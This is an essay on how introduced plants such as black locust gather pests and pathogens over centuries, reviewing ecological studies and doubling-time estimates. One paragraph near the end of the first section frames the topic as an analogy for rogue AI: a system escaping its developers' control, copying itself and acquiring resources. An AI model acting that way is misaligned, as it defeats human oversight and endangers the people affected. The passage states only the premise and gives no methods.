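# How introduced species gather natural enemies over time, and whether defenders would catch up with rogue AI in the same way

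## Introduced species, their natural enemies and residence time

An introduced species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not occur before. It usually leaves behind many of the insects, fungi and parasites that lived on it at home, then picks up new ones over decades and centuries. Ecologists have long asked how quickly this happens and whether the new enemies ever bring an invasive species under control. Black locust, an American tree now common across Europe, has been there long enough to illustrate both questions.

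### Black locust in Europe

Black locust (*Robinia pseudoacacia*) comes from the Appalachian and Ouachita mountains and the Ozark Plateau of the United States. Books usually say that Jean Robin, botanist to the French king Henri IV, brought it to Europe in 1601. Bouteiller, Verdu and colleagues (2019), in *A few north Appalachian populations are the source of European black locust*, think that date very unlikely because the tree is missing from the plant lists that Robin and his son produced in 1601 and 1620. It first appears in the 1634 garden list of the Englishman John Tradescant. Gardeners grew it as an ornament but lost interest early in the eighteenth century. Foresters began planting it for timber around 1750, and the English politician William Cobbett later boasted of having sold more than a million young trees, all from Pennsylvania seed. Bouteiller and colleagues also compared 818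 trees from both continents and traced the European ones to a limited number of Appalachian populations, which fits the documents.

For most of this time little harmed the tree. Mally, Ward and colleagues (2021) report in *Non-native plant drives the spatial dynamics of its herbivores* that a few European insects fed on it, to marginal effect. The insects that hurt it more came from America by accident, much later. Entomologists recorded an American sawfly on it in 1825 but no other American insect until 1970, when a leaf miner (a moth whose caterpillars tunnel inside the leaf) appeared in Italy. An aphid followed in 1978, a second leaf miner in Switzerland in 1983 and a gall midge in 2003. The midge spread at about 128 kilometres a year and reached 33 countries. Mally and colleagues count some 75 American plant-eaters that specialise on black locust, so about 70 have not yet reached Europe.

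More than 100 species of "microherbivores" now use black locust in Europe, according to iDiv, the German Centre for Integrative Biodiversity Research. These are small organisms that feed in or on living plant tissue: leaf miners, gall formers, mites, and the fungi that cause plant diseases. The tree can keep spreading despite these enemies, and the European Commission still describes it as highly invasive in *The invasive but useful black locust trees in Europe*.

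### Enemies, release and time

Ecologists call an introduced species invasive when it spreads widely or does harm in its new region. They disagree about the term, and only a small subset of the species that establish themselves qualify. A natural enemy is any organism that lives by harming another organism: a pathogen, a parasite, a herbivore, a predator, or a parasitoid, which is an insect whose young kill the host they grow in. Natural enemies can also have enemies of their own. For example, the leaf miner from Switzerland has acquired 37 species of parasitoid since reaching Europe.

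Some enemies are specialists, which use a single host or a few close relatives, and others are generalists, which use many, though host range varies along a scale. *Non-Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time and Range Expansion* (Schulte, Wahl and Staude, 2025), the study behind iDiv's account, sorts European microherbivores into four classes, from those with one recorded host to those whose hosts span more than three plant families. About 9,000 of the 26,140 microherbivore species depend on a single native plant, so they seem unlikely to start using an introduced American tree.

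Enemy release is the advantage an introduced species gains when fewer or weaker enemies attack it in its new range. According to the review *Enemy escape*, this requires that enemies limited the species in its native range and that the move weakened their control in a way they could not immediately reverse. The review calls the escape transient if the enemies later catch up through ecological or evolutionary change, and definitive if they cannot.

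Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, distinguish two ways a species can benefit from losing an enemy. In regulatory release, a species with poor defences against an enemy that kills or stunts it benefits immediately. In compensatory release, a species with good defences gains little at first, because the enemy was doing little harm. It may gain later if its defences used a lot of resources that it can now put into growth, either within a plant's life or over generations as those defences die out. This gain may be slow and small.

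Residence time is the number of years since the first record of an introduced species in its new region. It is usually a minimum estimate of how long the species has been there, because plants can grow unnoticed before a botanist records them. The figure for black locust depends on the date used. In 2025 its residence time was 424 years by the traditional story, 391 by Tradescant's list, and about 315 by the record of about 1710 that iDiv cites, which applies only to what is now the Czech Republic. Enemy accumulation is the gain of enemy species over the residence time.

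### Three routes to a new host

Some enemies travel with their host. Microbes come along in every invasion, according to the review *The impacts of biological invasions*, and larger organisms often do too. The Burmese python brought a parasite to Florida that has since moved into native hosts and spread hundreds of kilometres, as *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals* (2025) relates. Ecologists call this movement into native hosts spillover. Oomycetes, fungus-like organisms that cause plant diseases, mostly arrive in infected plant material or contaminated soil, as *Tree invasions and biosecurity* explains. The form in which a host travels therefore affects which enemies come with it. A sack of black locust seed, for example, carries no leaf miners. The host's place of origin also affects this, because each population in the old range may have only some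 of the species' enemies. Black locusts taken from a handful of Appalachian populations could bring only the enemies found in those populations.

Other enemies follow later from the old range, as the sawfly, the aphid, the midge and the two leaf miners did. They need their host to be there first, and they do better where it is more abundant. Mally and colleagues found that the local abundance of black locust was the most consistent predictor of where its three best-recorded American insects spread. Plant-eating insects have also followed plants worldwide. *New publication in Current Biology about historical insect invasions across trophic groups*, a University of Lausanne summary, describes a study of 5,839 introduced insect species in nine world regions, which found that invasions by plant-eating insects lagged about 80 years behind invasions by plants. That figure comes from correlating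 two historical curves, so it describes the general pattern of trade and travel and does not give a waiting time for any particular tree.

Finally, species already in the new region can start to use the newcomer, which is called a host shift. Gougherty, Klapwijk and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying the generalizable controls on insect associations of native and non-native trees* that native insects may be able to use a foreign tree immediately or may adapt to it over generations. Ecologists call it ecological fitting when the insect uses the tree with traits it already had. In Europe, a native powdery mildew with a broad host range now infects Canada goldenrod, a North American plant. Animals acquire local parasites in the same way. *Lessepsian migration and parasitism* describes a Red Sea barracuda that entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. The fish has six native Mediterranean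 parasites and three others that probably came with it from the Red Sea, although nobody has published records of them there.

That gap in the barracuda's records is typical. Sorting enemies by route requires knowing where each one came from, which is often unknown for microbes. *Abundance, origin, and phylogeny of plants do not predict community-level patterns of pathogen diversity and infection* reports a field survey in which native and introduced plants were equally diseased. Many of the pathogens occurred worldwide, so the survey could not distinguish those that had arrived with their hosts from those that were already there.

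### Richness, damage and control

Enemy richness is the number of enemy species recorded on a host. Enemy damage is the harm enemies do to individual hosts, such as the share of leaf eaten or growth lost. Population control means that enemies keep the host's numbers well below what its resources would allow. A host can have many recorded enemy species without being controlled by them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

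Suppose a valley has room for 10,000 shrubs of an introduced species. Each shrub drops 1,000 seeds in its lifetime, and one seed in a hundred would grow to adulthood if it found space, so each shrub has ten potential successors for its one place. Twenty years after the shrub arrives, two insect species eat 1 per cent of its leaves. After two hundred years, forty enemy species eat 10 per cent, and seed output has fallen in proportion, to 900 per shrub. The number of enemy species has risen twentyfold and leaf damage tenfold, but the valley still holds 10,000 shrubs because nine potential successors compete for each place. Then a weevil arrives whose grubs destroy 95 per cent of the seeds. That leaves 45 seeds per shrub, or 0.45 of a successor, so the next generation numbers about 4,500.

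No one could have predicted the weevil's effect from the count of species, because it depended on which stage of the shrub's life the weevil attacked and how heavily. Real cases resemble both halves of the example. When researchers removed the insects that eat nodding thistle's seeds in its native range, the thistle's population growth rose more than 2.5-fold, a result that *Enemy escape* gives as a good test at the level of whole populations. But although an introduced population of European beachgrass had fewer harmful soil nematodes, sterilising the soil to remove the remaining enemies did not improve germination or seedling survival and growth, according to Colautti and colleagues. Schulte and colleagues likewise caution that their counts apply "to richness only", and that the amount of plant eaten may show a different pattern.

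### Studying change that takes centuries

Black locust has been in Europe for longer than any research project lasts, so ecologists mostly reconstruct slow change from indirect evidence. The most common method is the chronosequence, in which researchers compare species or places with different residence times and treat the differences as stages in a single history. For example, they use a plant that arrived in 1700 to predict what a plant that arrived in 1900 will be like around 2225. Schulte and colleagues did this with 942 introduced plants in Europe, using a database of 127,032 recorded pairings of plant and microherbivore, and found that plants introduced earlier had more recorded enemies.

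The method assumes that early and late arrivals differ only in time since introduction, but early arrivals have also had longer to spread, and widespread plants meet more insects. Schulte and colleagues put range size and introduction date into one statistical model and found that each had an independent effect. Range size alone accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in enemy richness, and introduction date alone for only 3.5 per cent. Botanists also study common plants more closely, which lengthens the lists of enemies recorded on them even if those plants don't have more enemies. To check this, the team repeated part of the analysis on the German flora, where recording is more even, and the effect of range size held up. This supports the effect of range size more than the effect of time.

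The records have other problems. Schulte and colleagues found introduction dates for only 1,005 of their 3,535 introduced plants, and these included pre-1492 dates for a tobacco and for American pokeweed, which they discarded as likely errors. The database does not separate native enemies from foreign ones, so it does not show which route an enemy took. A list compiled from published records also only gets longer, and a fungus found once, decades ago, counts the same as one that spots the leaves every summer. Plants that arrived and died out are mostly absent from such comparisons, so if enemies killed off some of them, the chronosequence leaves out the cases in which enemies mattered most.

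The first record of an enemy, like that of a host, can be later than its arrival. The leaf miner that entomologists discovered near Basel in 1983 was already common there that year, so it must have arrived earlier. Comparisons with the old range are also biased, because scientists often know a species' enemies better in its native range, and an introduced animal can seem to have lost parasites that nobody has looked for. Colautti and colleagues cite a check of 26 randomly chosen studies of parasites in rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, which have all invaded much of the world. Only five of the studies dealt with the introduced ranges.

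Herbaria, the collections of pressed and dated plants in museums and universities, provide something closer to a true time series. *Testing enemy release of non-native plants across time and space* (2022) used Norwegian specimens to follow ten introduced species. Bite marks and leaf mines on a pressed leaf are direct evidence of damage, unlike a species list. But collectors tend to pick good-looking specimens, so herbaria probably understate the absolute level of damage, and a change in collectors' habits could be mistaken for a change in the insects. Dried leaves also don't show root disease or how many plants stood in the field. A time series also can't separate the effect of residence time from the effects of everything else that changed. For example, *Biotic and abiotic factors causing the collapse of Robinia pseudoacacia L. veteran trees in urban environments* reports that black locust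 in Poland now suffers from a wider range of pests and diseases than it used to, but this follows both more than 200 years in the country and two decades of marked warming.

In a common garden, researchers grow native and introduced plants side by side, in the same soil and weather, and measure what gets eaten. This removes many of the differences that confound field surveys. Colautti and colleagues describe one such experiment that paired 15 introduced plants with native relatives. Some of the introduced plants suffered less damage, but many did not, and the overall trend was toward slightly more damage on introduced plants. *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory* (2024), a study of botanic gardens in Europe, found less damage on introduced plants than on natives, with the largest gap for species that had not established themselves in the wild. Release from enemies may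 therefore fade as a plant establishes itself, though this is again a comparison between species, using establishment as a proxy for time. A garden also samples the enemies at one site over a few seasons, and it measures harm to individual plants. To learn whether enemies limit a population, researchers have to remove them and track the number of plants, as with the nodding thistle, and few studies of invaders have done this.

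There is plenty of evidence on how many enemies an introduced species gathers, less on how much harm they do, and least on whether they ever bring the species under control and how long that takes. The same question now comes up about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and operators and may copy itself or acquire resources. Would human defenders who start out behind such a system catch up with it, as an invader's enemies are thought to, and would they do it in time?

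## How the number of enemy species on introduced plants grows with time

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about whether the number of enemy species on an introduced plant levels off within a few centuries or keeps increasing for much longer. A plant that regains a full set of enemies in two hundred years has a fairly short release from them, but if it takes a thousand years, the release is in practice permanent. Most later evidence favours the slow increase, but the area a plant covers matters at least as much as how long ago it was introduced.

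### The dispute over time and area

Biologists used to think that some communities had more species mainly because they were older and had had longer to gain them. Strong (1974), in *Nonasymptotic Species Richness Models and the Insects of British Trees*, called such explanations nonasymptotic because they leave out any feedback that slows the gain of species as their number grows. He thought this feedback existed and that communities filled up quickly.

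He tested this on Britain's trees, some of which had grown there since soon after the last ice age, while people had brought others within the past two thousand years. Botanists had mapped the trees' ranges, and entomologists had listed the insects on each. He plotted the number of insect species on each tree against the area it covered, on logarithmic scales. Widespread trees had more insects, and introduced trees fell no further below the trend line than natives did. Date of introduction didn't correlate with the number of insects either. He concluded that each introduced tree had already gathered as many insects as a native with the same range. Strong and Levin (1975), in *Species Richness of the Parasitic Fungi of British Trees*, reached the same conclusion for fungi. Trees with larger ranges had more fungi (a correlation of 0.53, so range accounted for a little over a quarter of the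 variation), and Strong and Levin could not show that introduced trees had fewer fungi than natives for the area they covered.

Crops allow a cleaner comparison because people have planted the same species in many places at different dates. Strong found that cacao plantations outside the plant's home region gained pests quickly, mostly local insects that had moved onto it. In *Time and the Number of Herbivore Species*, Strong, McCoy and Rey (1977) used planting dates, cultivated areas and pest lists for sugarcane in 51 regions, and could not detect any effect of time on the number of pests. They inferred that the number levels off within a few hundred years at most, at a level that depends on the crop's range, and urged ecologists to abandon the time hypothesis for parasites.

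Blaustein, Kuris and Alio (1983), in *Pest and Parasite Species-Richness Problems*, accepted the crop evidence but thought the British tree analysis was faulty. Strong had counted several native genera as single trees, while every introduced tree was a single species. He treated the 18 willow species, with 266 insect species between them, as one tree, and added up their ranges to get an area more than three times that of Great Britain. Blaustein and colleagues removed the genera and compared 11 native species with seven introduced ones. Ten of the 11 natives then lay above the line fitted to the introduced trees, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the introduced trees, black locust had one recorded insect species and sycamore had 15. Sycamore covered almost exactly as much of Britain and Ireland as native ash, which had 41.

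The introduced trees had been in Britain for 300 to 1,900 years, so Blaustein and colleagues concluded that catching up takes longer than that. A sample of 18 trees is weak evidence for this conclusion. The correction also removed the relationship between range and insect number among the native trees, and Strong's argument depended on that relationship.

They offered Monterey pine as a counterexample to the crops. Foresters began planting this Californian tree in Australia and New Zealand in the 1860s or 1870s, and by about 1980 the two countries had 1.2 million hectares of it, roughly 150 times the 8,000 hectares of native stands. In California, the entomologist C. P. Ohmart found 146 insect species that feed on it. The southern plantations had stayed mostly free of pests for a century, and he described insect grazing there as "very low". His description concerns damage more than the number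 of species, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large planted area soon brings a full set of enemies.

Blaustein and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile the cases. Generalist insects can move onto a new plant almost at once, but specialists should accumulate slowly because they have to evolve the ability to use the plant or arrive from its old range. A hawthorn brought to Oregon about a century earlier fitted this pattern. It had about as many insect species as the native hawthorn nearby, but two specialised gall midges stayed almost entirely on the native.

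*The number of species of insects associated with British trees* (Kennedy, Southwood and Grafen, 1984) reanalysed the British trees using an updated insect list and revised estimates of how common each of 28 tree species or genera was. Tree abundance, time in Britain and whether the tree was evergreen together accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in insect numbers, which put time back among the three best predictors. Adding relatedness to other trees, height and leaf length raised this to 82 per cent. But the trees included natives that had been in Britain for thousands of years, so the effect of time may come largely from the contrast between ancient natives and recent arrivals. The analysis gives little idea of how fast a tree gains insects in its first few centuries.

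Kelly and Southwood (1999), in *Species richness and resource availability*, returned to the insect list that Southwood had originally compiled. After accounting for how related trees tend to share insects, they found that a tree's availability still predicted its insect richness well, with a correlation of 0.852. Abundance predicted it much better than range did, so range may matter mostly as a rough guide to how much of the plant there is for an insect to find.

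These analyses all either mixed native and introduced trees or dealt with crops. In *Species richness of herbivores on exotic host plants*, Brändle, Kühn and colleagues (2008) looked at introduced plants as a group and found more herbivore species on those that had been in their new region longer.

### Pathogens on European plants in the United States

Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, compared the number of pathogen species on plants in their native and introduced ranges. They randomly sampled 473 European flowering plants that now grow wild in the United States and kept the 124 that had all the necessary data. For each plant, they counted the viruses and the rust, smut and powdery mildew fungi reported on it in Europe and in America. These fungi feed on living leaves, stems and flowers. The study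 did not count root rots, bacteria or insects.

The team counted residence time from a plant's first known date in North America to 2003. They measured its American range by adding up the areas of the states and territories that reported it, leaving out Alaska. They also recorded whether people had used the plant heavily in farming, and three traits that might affect disease: height, thick-skinned leaves and tolerance of poor soils. Each statistical model included the number of scientific citations for the plant in that region, as a measure of how closely people had studied it.

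Plants that had arrived 400 years earlier had about six times as many pathogens as plants that had arrived 40 years earlier. Plants with the largest American ranges had 21 times as many as those with the smallest, and farmed plants had more than five times as many as the others. All three effects held when the team put them into one model. The three plant traits hardly mattered in America, although in their native range, plants adapted to fertile soils had over 50 per cent more pathogens. Mitchell and colleagues explain this contrast by arguing that a plant's traits can affect its diseases only once it has encountered the pathogens, and that many of those encounters have yet to happen in a new region.

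Even the plants that had been in America longest, 403 years, had 60 per cent fewer recorded pathogens there than in Europe. The team added a curved term for time to the model to test whether the rise was slowing, but it didn't improve the fit. They point out that the plants had at least 8,000 years to gather their European pathogens, about 20 times as long as any had spent in America. From their data and a few comparisons over shorter and longer periods, they suggest that the number of pathogens may level off on a scale of roughly a thousand years.

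Individual plants varied a great deal around the average. Recent arrivals nearly all had few pathogens, while old arrivals had either few or many. Time seems to give a plant more chances to pick up enemies without ensuring that it does. The team scored each model with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra variables, so lower is better. Dropping time from the full model raised the score from 126 to 142, which is clearly worse. But a model with only time and the three traits scored 170, barely better than the 172 for the traits alone. A plot of pathogens against age that ignored range and farming would have shown very little effect of time.

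### Insects, mites and fungi on introduced plants in Europe

Schulte and colleagues drew on a far larger set of records, the 127,032 pairings of plant and microherbivore in the Plant Parasites of Europe database. The Dutch entomologist Willem Ellis compiled the database over 25 years from thousands of publications. It leaves out caterpillars that feed in the open. Native woody plants averaged 6.17 recorded enemies and introduced woody plants 2.24. Among non-woody plants, the averages were 4.13 for native plants and 1.84 for introduced ones.

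The model of 942 introduced plants accounted for arrival date, range size, distance from the plant's home region and relatedness to native plants, which had almost no effect at this scale. Non-woody plants that arrived 100 years earlier had 25 per cent more enemy species, and woody plants had 38 per cent more. Non-woody plants with a tenfold larger range had 1.65 times as many enemy species, and woody plants had 2.03 times as many.

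The team used these lines to calculate when an introduced plant reaches the average number of enemy species for native plants of the same growth form. Non-woody plants reached that average if they arrived by about 1719, 306 years before the study, and woody plants if they arrived by about 1845, 180 years before it. A plant of average age reached it once its range passed about 1.1 million square kilometres for non-woody plants, which is close to the average native range, or about 270,000 square kilometres for woody plants.

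Even when introduced plants had as many enemy species as native plants, the kinds of enemy differed. For introduced plants with ranges above those thresholds, Schulte and colleagues counted how many plant species each enemy could use. On average, these enemies could use about twice as many plant species as the enemies of native plants (30.3 against 15.3 for non-woody plants, and 28.6 against 12.0 for woody plants). This partly fits what Blaustein and colleagues predicted in 1983. But if specialists arrive late, their share should rise with time since introduction, and Schulte and colleagues saw no clear shift. Specialists may need longer to arrive than the five centuries that the data cover.

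### Doubling times

The American and European results become easier to compare as doubling times. If the number of enemies rises by a constant percentage each year, then after t years it is

N(t) = N(0) × 10^(b × t)

where b is the slope on a logarithmic scale. The number doubles when b × t equals the logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by b. Schulte and colleagues give b directly. For the American plants it comes from the sixfold rise over the 360 years between a residence of 40 years and one of 400.

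| Plants | Slope b per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| European plants in the United States, pathogens (Mitchell and colleagues) | log 6 ÷ 360 = 0.778 ÷ 360 = 0.00216 | 0.301 ÷ 0.00216 = about 140 years |
| Introduced non-woody plants in Europe, microherbivores (Schulte and colleagues) | 0.00097 | 0.301 ÷ 0.00097 = about 310 years |
| Introduced woody plants in Europe, microherbivores (Schulte and colleagues) | 0.0014 | 0.301 ÷ 0.0014 = about 215 years |

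The European figures are imprecise. Within two standard errors of the slope, the doubling time ranges from about 210 to 590 years for non-woody plants and from about 155 to 350 years for woody ones. The American figure depends on two points of a fitted curve and is probably at least as uncertain.

Both teams also assumed a constant percentage increase by modelling the logarithm of the count. If a plant instead gained the same number of pathogens each year, the doubling time would lengthen as the plant aged, and 140 years would be only an average. For example, if a plant had one unit of pathogens after 40 years and six after 400, a steady gain would add one unit every 72 years. The count would then take 72 years to go from one to two but 216 years to go from three to six. Mitchell and colleagues tested for this slowing on the logarithmic scale and did not find it, but with 124 widely scattered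 plants they could have missed a moderate slowing.

All three figures hold range constant, but real plants spread as they age. This makes little difference in the American data, where residence time and range were unrelated (a correlation of 0.003). In Europe, older arrivals had larger ranges, so a typical plant gains enemies faster than the table implies. For example, if a woody plant's range grows tenfold over 200 years, the spread multiplies its number of enemy species by 2.03, and the 200 years multiply it by another 1.91. The total increase is nearly fourfold, or a doubling about every century.

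### Why the studies put parity at different dates

Strong expected introduced plants to catch up within about 300 years. Schulte and colleagues estimated 180 to 306 years, and Mitchell and colleagues estimated roughly a thousand. Extending the American curve gives nearly 600 years after arrival, because a plant with 40 per cent of its European pathogens after 403 years needs 2.5 times as many, which is 1.3 doublings or about 185 more years. This assumes the rise doesn't slow, but it probably would as the plant ran out of new pathogens to meet.

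Much of the disagreement comes from what each team meant by catching up. Mitchell and colleagues compared each plant with its own European list, while Schulte and colleagues compared introduced plants with the average native. A plant with thirty enemies at home and eight in Europe has lost most of its enemies, but it still has about twice as many as the average native non-woody plant, which has about four on record. That average is low because most plants have very few enemies, although a few, such as the oaks, have hundreds. Strong compared introduced trees with equally widespread native trees, a standard that a rare introduced tree can meet with hardly any insects.

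The dates also depend on which plants are included. The European database leaves out introduced plants with no recorded enemies, whereas Mitchell and colleagues kept plants with no American pathogens. The 942 plants behind the European dates were unusually rich in enemies. The model estimated roughly 2.7 to 2.9 enemies for non-woody plants and 4.7 to 5.8 for woody ones, depending on whether they had native relatives, compared with averages of 1.84 and 2.24 for all introduced plants in the database. Botanists have dates and maps for the plants they know best, and these tend to have the longest enemy lists. The average introduced woody plant needs to go from 2.24 to 6.17 enemies to match the natives, which at 215 years per doubling would take about 310 years beyond the time it has already been in Europe. For non-woody plants the figure is about 360 years. The dates of 1719 and 1845 are therefore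 better read as applying to well-recorded, fairly widespread plants.

The kinds of enemy probably explain some of the rest. Rusts, smuts and powdery mildews feed on living tissue, and many can use only a few host species. They should be slower to take up a foreign plant than the broad mixture of insects, mites and fungi in the European records, where generalists account for much of the catching up. The number of enemies on sugarcane should also level off quickly, because farmers grow it densely over large areas and watch it closely for pests. The number on a roadside weed in the same country could take far longer to level off, even if every insect there could eat it.

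### Range, farming and study effort

A larger range can have the same effect on the enemy count as many years of residence. In the European model, a tenfold larger range raised the logarithm of the enemy count by 0.218 for non-woody plants, and each year of residence raised it by 0.00097, so the larger range was equivalent to about 225 years. For woody plants, the increases were 0.308 and 0.0014, which makes the larger range equivalent to about 220 years. In the American data, enemy counts differed 21-fold between plants with the smallest and largest ranges. That is 4.4 doublings, or about 610 years at 140 years per doubling. Farming raised the count fivefold, equivalent to more than 300 years. By this measure, a plant that people sow across a continent can gain as many enemies in decades as an unpopular garden plant would in centuries.

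But a wide range might not itself cause the extra enemies. Plants that need a lot of nitrogen tend to spread widely and put less into defending their leaves, so the same trait could explain both the wide range and the long enemy list. Schulte and colleagues allowed for each plant's nutrient needs and leaf nitrogen in the German flora, and range still had an effect. They think common plants have more enemies because they meet more of the insects and fungi that could use them. Mitchell and colleagues explain the effects of range, time and farming in much the same way, since each increases a plant's contact with possible pathogens. They also had habitat data for Europe, where plants found in the most habitat types had over four times as many pathogens as plants confined to one. Range mattered much less once they allowed for habitat.

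The effect of range is hard to reconcile with enemy release. If introduced plants spread because they escaped their enemies, the most widespread plants should have the fewest enemies, but they have the most. Schulte and colleagues note that a wide range does not make a plant invasive, since many invaders dominate a few places without covering much of a continent. A plant could also spread while it had few enemies, then gain more because it had spread. A single list of present-day enemies can't distinguish between these possibilities.

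The measures of range are also crude. The American method counts a plant found in one Texas county as occupying the whole state. This may partly explain why range and residence time were unrelated in those data, when plants elsewhere usually spread further the longer they have been present. If so, some of the sixfold rise that Mitchell and colleagues attributed to time could be due to spread within states. Farmed plants also had ranges 47 per cent larger on average than other plants, though farming and range each still had an effect when the models included both.

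Uneven study effort affects the American counts too. Adjusting for citations improved the American models considerably but did not change their conclusions. Citations are an imperfect measure of study effort, because a plant can have a large literature on its chemistry or its value as fodder and very little on its diseases. The bias is probably greatest for farmed plants, since plant pathologists mainly study crops, so the fivefold effect of farming may be partly a result of closer study. Farmed plants in these data had not been in America noticeably longer than the others, so the sixfold rise with time is unlikely to be only a result of older introductions being crops. It could still be partly because botanists have had longer to study the older introductions.

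### Fungi under alien trees in Czech parks

Vlk, Odriozola and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *From pathogens to partners*. They took soil from beneath 520 foreign trees of 73 species in 48 Czech chateau parks, whose owners had collected exotic trees for generations. They sequenced the fungal DNA in the soil and used a reference database to sort the fungi by way of life. These included plant pathogens and ectomycorrhizal fungi, which sheathe the roots of trees such as pines and oaks and supply them with nutrients in return for sugars. They then compared tree species that had been in the Czech lands for different lengths of time.

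Vlk and colleagues tested the expectation that introduced plants accumulate enemies over time and found the opposite. The longer a species had been present, the smaller the share of pathogens in the soil beneath it, whether they counted fungal species or DNA sequences. Among trees that form ectomycorrhizal partnerships, the share of partner fungi rose with time.

However, the measure is a proportion, which can fall even if no pathogens disappear. If the soil under a newly introduced pine holds ten species of pathogen and twenty of partner fungi, and the soil under a long-established one holds the same ten pathogens and forty partners, the pathogens' share falls from 33 to 20 per cent. Vlk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether pathogens declined or partners increased. But the share of pathogens also fell under trees that don't form ectomycorrhizal partnerships, where a build-up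 of partners is a less obvious explanation.

The choice of trees could also produce a decline. The team sampled healthy, full-grown trees, and park gardeners will have removed many that sickened. If susceptible trees disappear over the years, the old introductions still standing are the resistant ones. Vlk and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that long-lived trees may build up stronger defences or that people may have chosen hardy kinds to begin with.

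These results also conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Mitchell and colleagues counted every pathogen of certain kinds reported in the United States on each plant species. Vlk and colleagues measured what was in the soil around particular trees, including leaf pathogens and pathogens that may never infect those trees. A species can gain enemies across a country while the soil under its healthiest specimens becomes relatively poorer in them. In the Czech study, soil under alien trees had about twice the relative richness of pathogens and about three times the relative abundance found under native trees, and the fungal communities of the two groups did not grow more alike with time.

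## Where the enemies come from, the old range or the new one

The European enemy lists and the soil samples from Czech parks don't show whether a fungus or insect followed the plant from its home region or already lived in the new one. An enemy from the old range can already find the plant, get past its defences and breed on it. But something has to carry it to the new region, usually by accident, so its arrival should depend on trade and luck. Native enemies are present from the first day but may be unable to use a plant they have never met, so the number the plant gains should depend on how many local species it meets and how closely it resembles what they already eat.

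### Old and resident pathogens in North America

Mitchell and Pulley (2008), in *The fate of introduced plants*, tested this on 226 plants that came from Europe and the Mediterranean and now grow wild in North America. They counted the same kinds of pathogen as Mitchell and colleagues did in 2010, but counted those from abroad separately from those resident in North America. They measured a plant's range as the number of US states it had reached, and worked out arrival dates from early floras and historical writings, including lists of colonial seed catalogues.

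For the pathogens from abroad, they expected time to matter more than range, because each year gives a pathogen another chance to cross the ocean and establish itself. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these chances add up. Suppose a plant left 20 pathogens behind, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of following it. The chance that a given pathogen has arrived after t years is

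1 − 0.995^t

which is 18 per cent after 40 years and 87 per cent after 400. The plant would have regained about four of its pathogens by the first date and about 17 by the second, without spreading at all, provided the pathogens could find it.

Resident pathogens don't depend on such luck. But most of them live in only part of the continent and pass mainly between neighbouring plants, so a host is exposed to new ones when it spreads to new places. Mitchell and Pulley therefore expected range to matter more than time for this group, and the number of resident pathogens did rise strongly with range and only weakly with time. The number of pathogens from abroad rose strongly with both, which fitted the expectation less well. A widespread plant may give a pathogen arriving from abroad more places to land.

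The conference summary of this work gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it mentions no correction for how closely botanists had studied each plant. If the contrast is real, enemies from the old range probably account for much of the sixfold rise with residence time that Mitchell and colleagues later found among 124 European plants. A plant that stayed in one valley for 300 years could still have very few native pathogens.

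### Fungi reaching New Zealand

The invented example keeps the yearly chance of arrival constant, but in New Zealand the arrival rate has risen. Duncan, Sikes and colleagues (2014), in *Temporary enemy release*, used more than 13,000 records of fungi on over 1,000 introduced plant species, collected over 130 years. Pathologists find more new fungi in years when they collect more, so the team modelled arrival separately from discovery, which depended on collecting effort. They estimated that about 3 species of foreign fungus arrived on introduced plants each year around 1900 and about 20 a year by 2010. For fungi classed as pathogens, the rate rose from 2.5 to 11 a year. Botanists had recorded just over 1,000 foreign fungi on these plants, and the team estimated that another 200 had arrived unnoticed.

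In any chronosequence, an older plant's history may be a poor guide to a younger one's future. A plant introduced in 1900 spent its first decades in a country that received few new fungi, while one introduced in 1990 faced several times as many arrivals from the start. Plants also gained fungi at very different rates. Among 59 hosts with at least 15 recorded fungi, the slowest gained one species every 20 years and the fastest more than one a year. Most introduced plants have fewer recorded fungi than these 59, so they have probably gained them more slowly.

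Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018), in *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, looked more narrowly at 131 introduced plants of economic importance and the 466 pathogens that first turned up in New Zealand on one of them. Arrivals rose along with imports until about 1980, then levelled off even though imports kept growing. Arrivals on crops and pasture plants began to fall in the 1960s and 1970s, while arrivals on forest and fruit trees kept rising.

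Sikes and colleagues attribute the difference to biosecurity. New Zealand set up a plant quarantine service in 1952 and joined an international seed certification scheme in 1967, and most of its crop and pasture plants come in as seed. Tree pathogens can also arrive in soil, live plants and wooden packaging, which the authorities controlled later or less strictly. The evidence is mainly that the dates match. Arrivals would also fall if the pathogens that travel easily had already arrived. Sikes and colleagues think that unlikely, because seven of the ten plants with the most pathogens still have fewer than 40 per cent of the fungal pathogens recorded on them worldwide. Some of the missing pathogens may be unable to live in New Zealand, though, so fewer may be left to arrive than that figure suggests. If the biosecurity explanation is right, people can keep a plant free of its old enemies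 for longer, and they spend a great deal of money doing so for crops.

Such counts also depend on who compiled the list. *Biological invasions*, a global review, gives 180 alien fungi for New Zealand from one database and more than 2,000 from another.

A fungus that is foreign to New Zealand does not necessarily come from its host's old range either. In *Are novel and co-xenic associations common*, Schertler, Lenzner and colleagues (2026) call a pairing co-xenic when the plant and the pathogen are both foreign and come from different places. Myrtle rust, a South American fungus, infects the rose apple, a widely planted Asian tree. The rust had earlier moved from native South American trees onto plantation eucalypts there, which made it a resident enemy of the eucalypts. It has since reached Australia, where most eucalypts come from. So one fungus can be a native enemy, an old enemy or neither,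 depending on the host and the country.

Schertler and colleagues tried to sort 13,609 pairings between plants and pathogens living outside their native range into new and old. About 53 per cent were new, including foreign pathogens on native plants. Only 154 pairings, or 1.1 per cent, were clearly old. That share is almost certainly too low, because a pairing counted as old only if someone had recorded it in a place where both the plant and the pathogen were native. The team could not classify another 46 per cent, mostly because it lacked information on where the pathogen came from.

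### Related plants and shared pathogens

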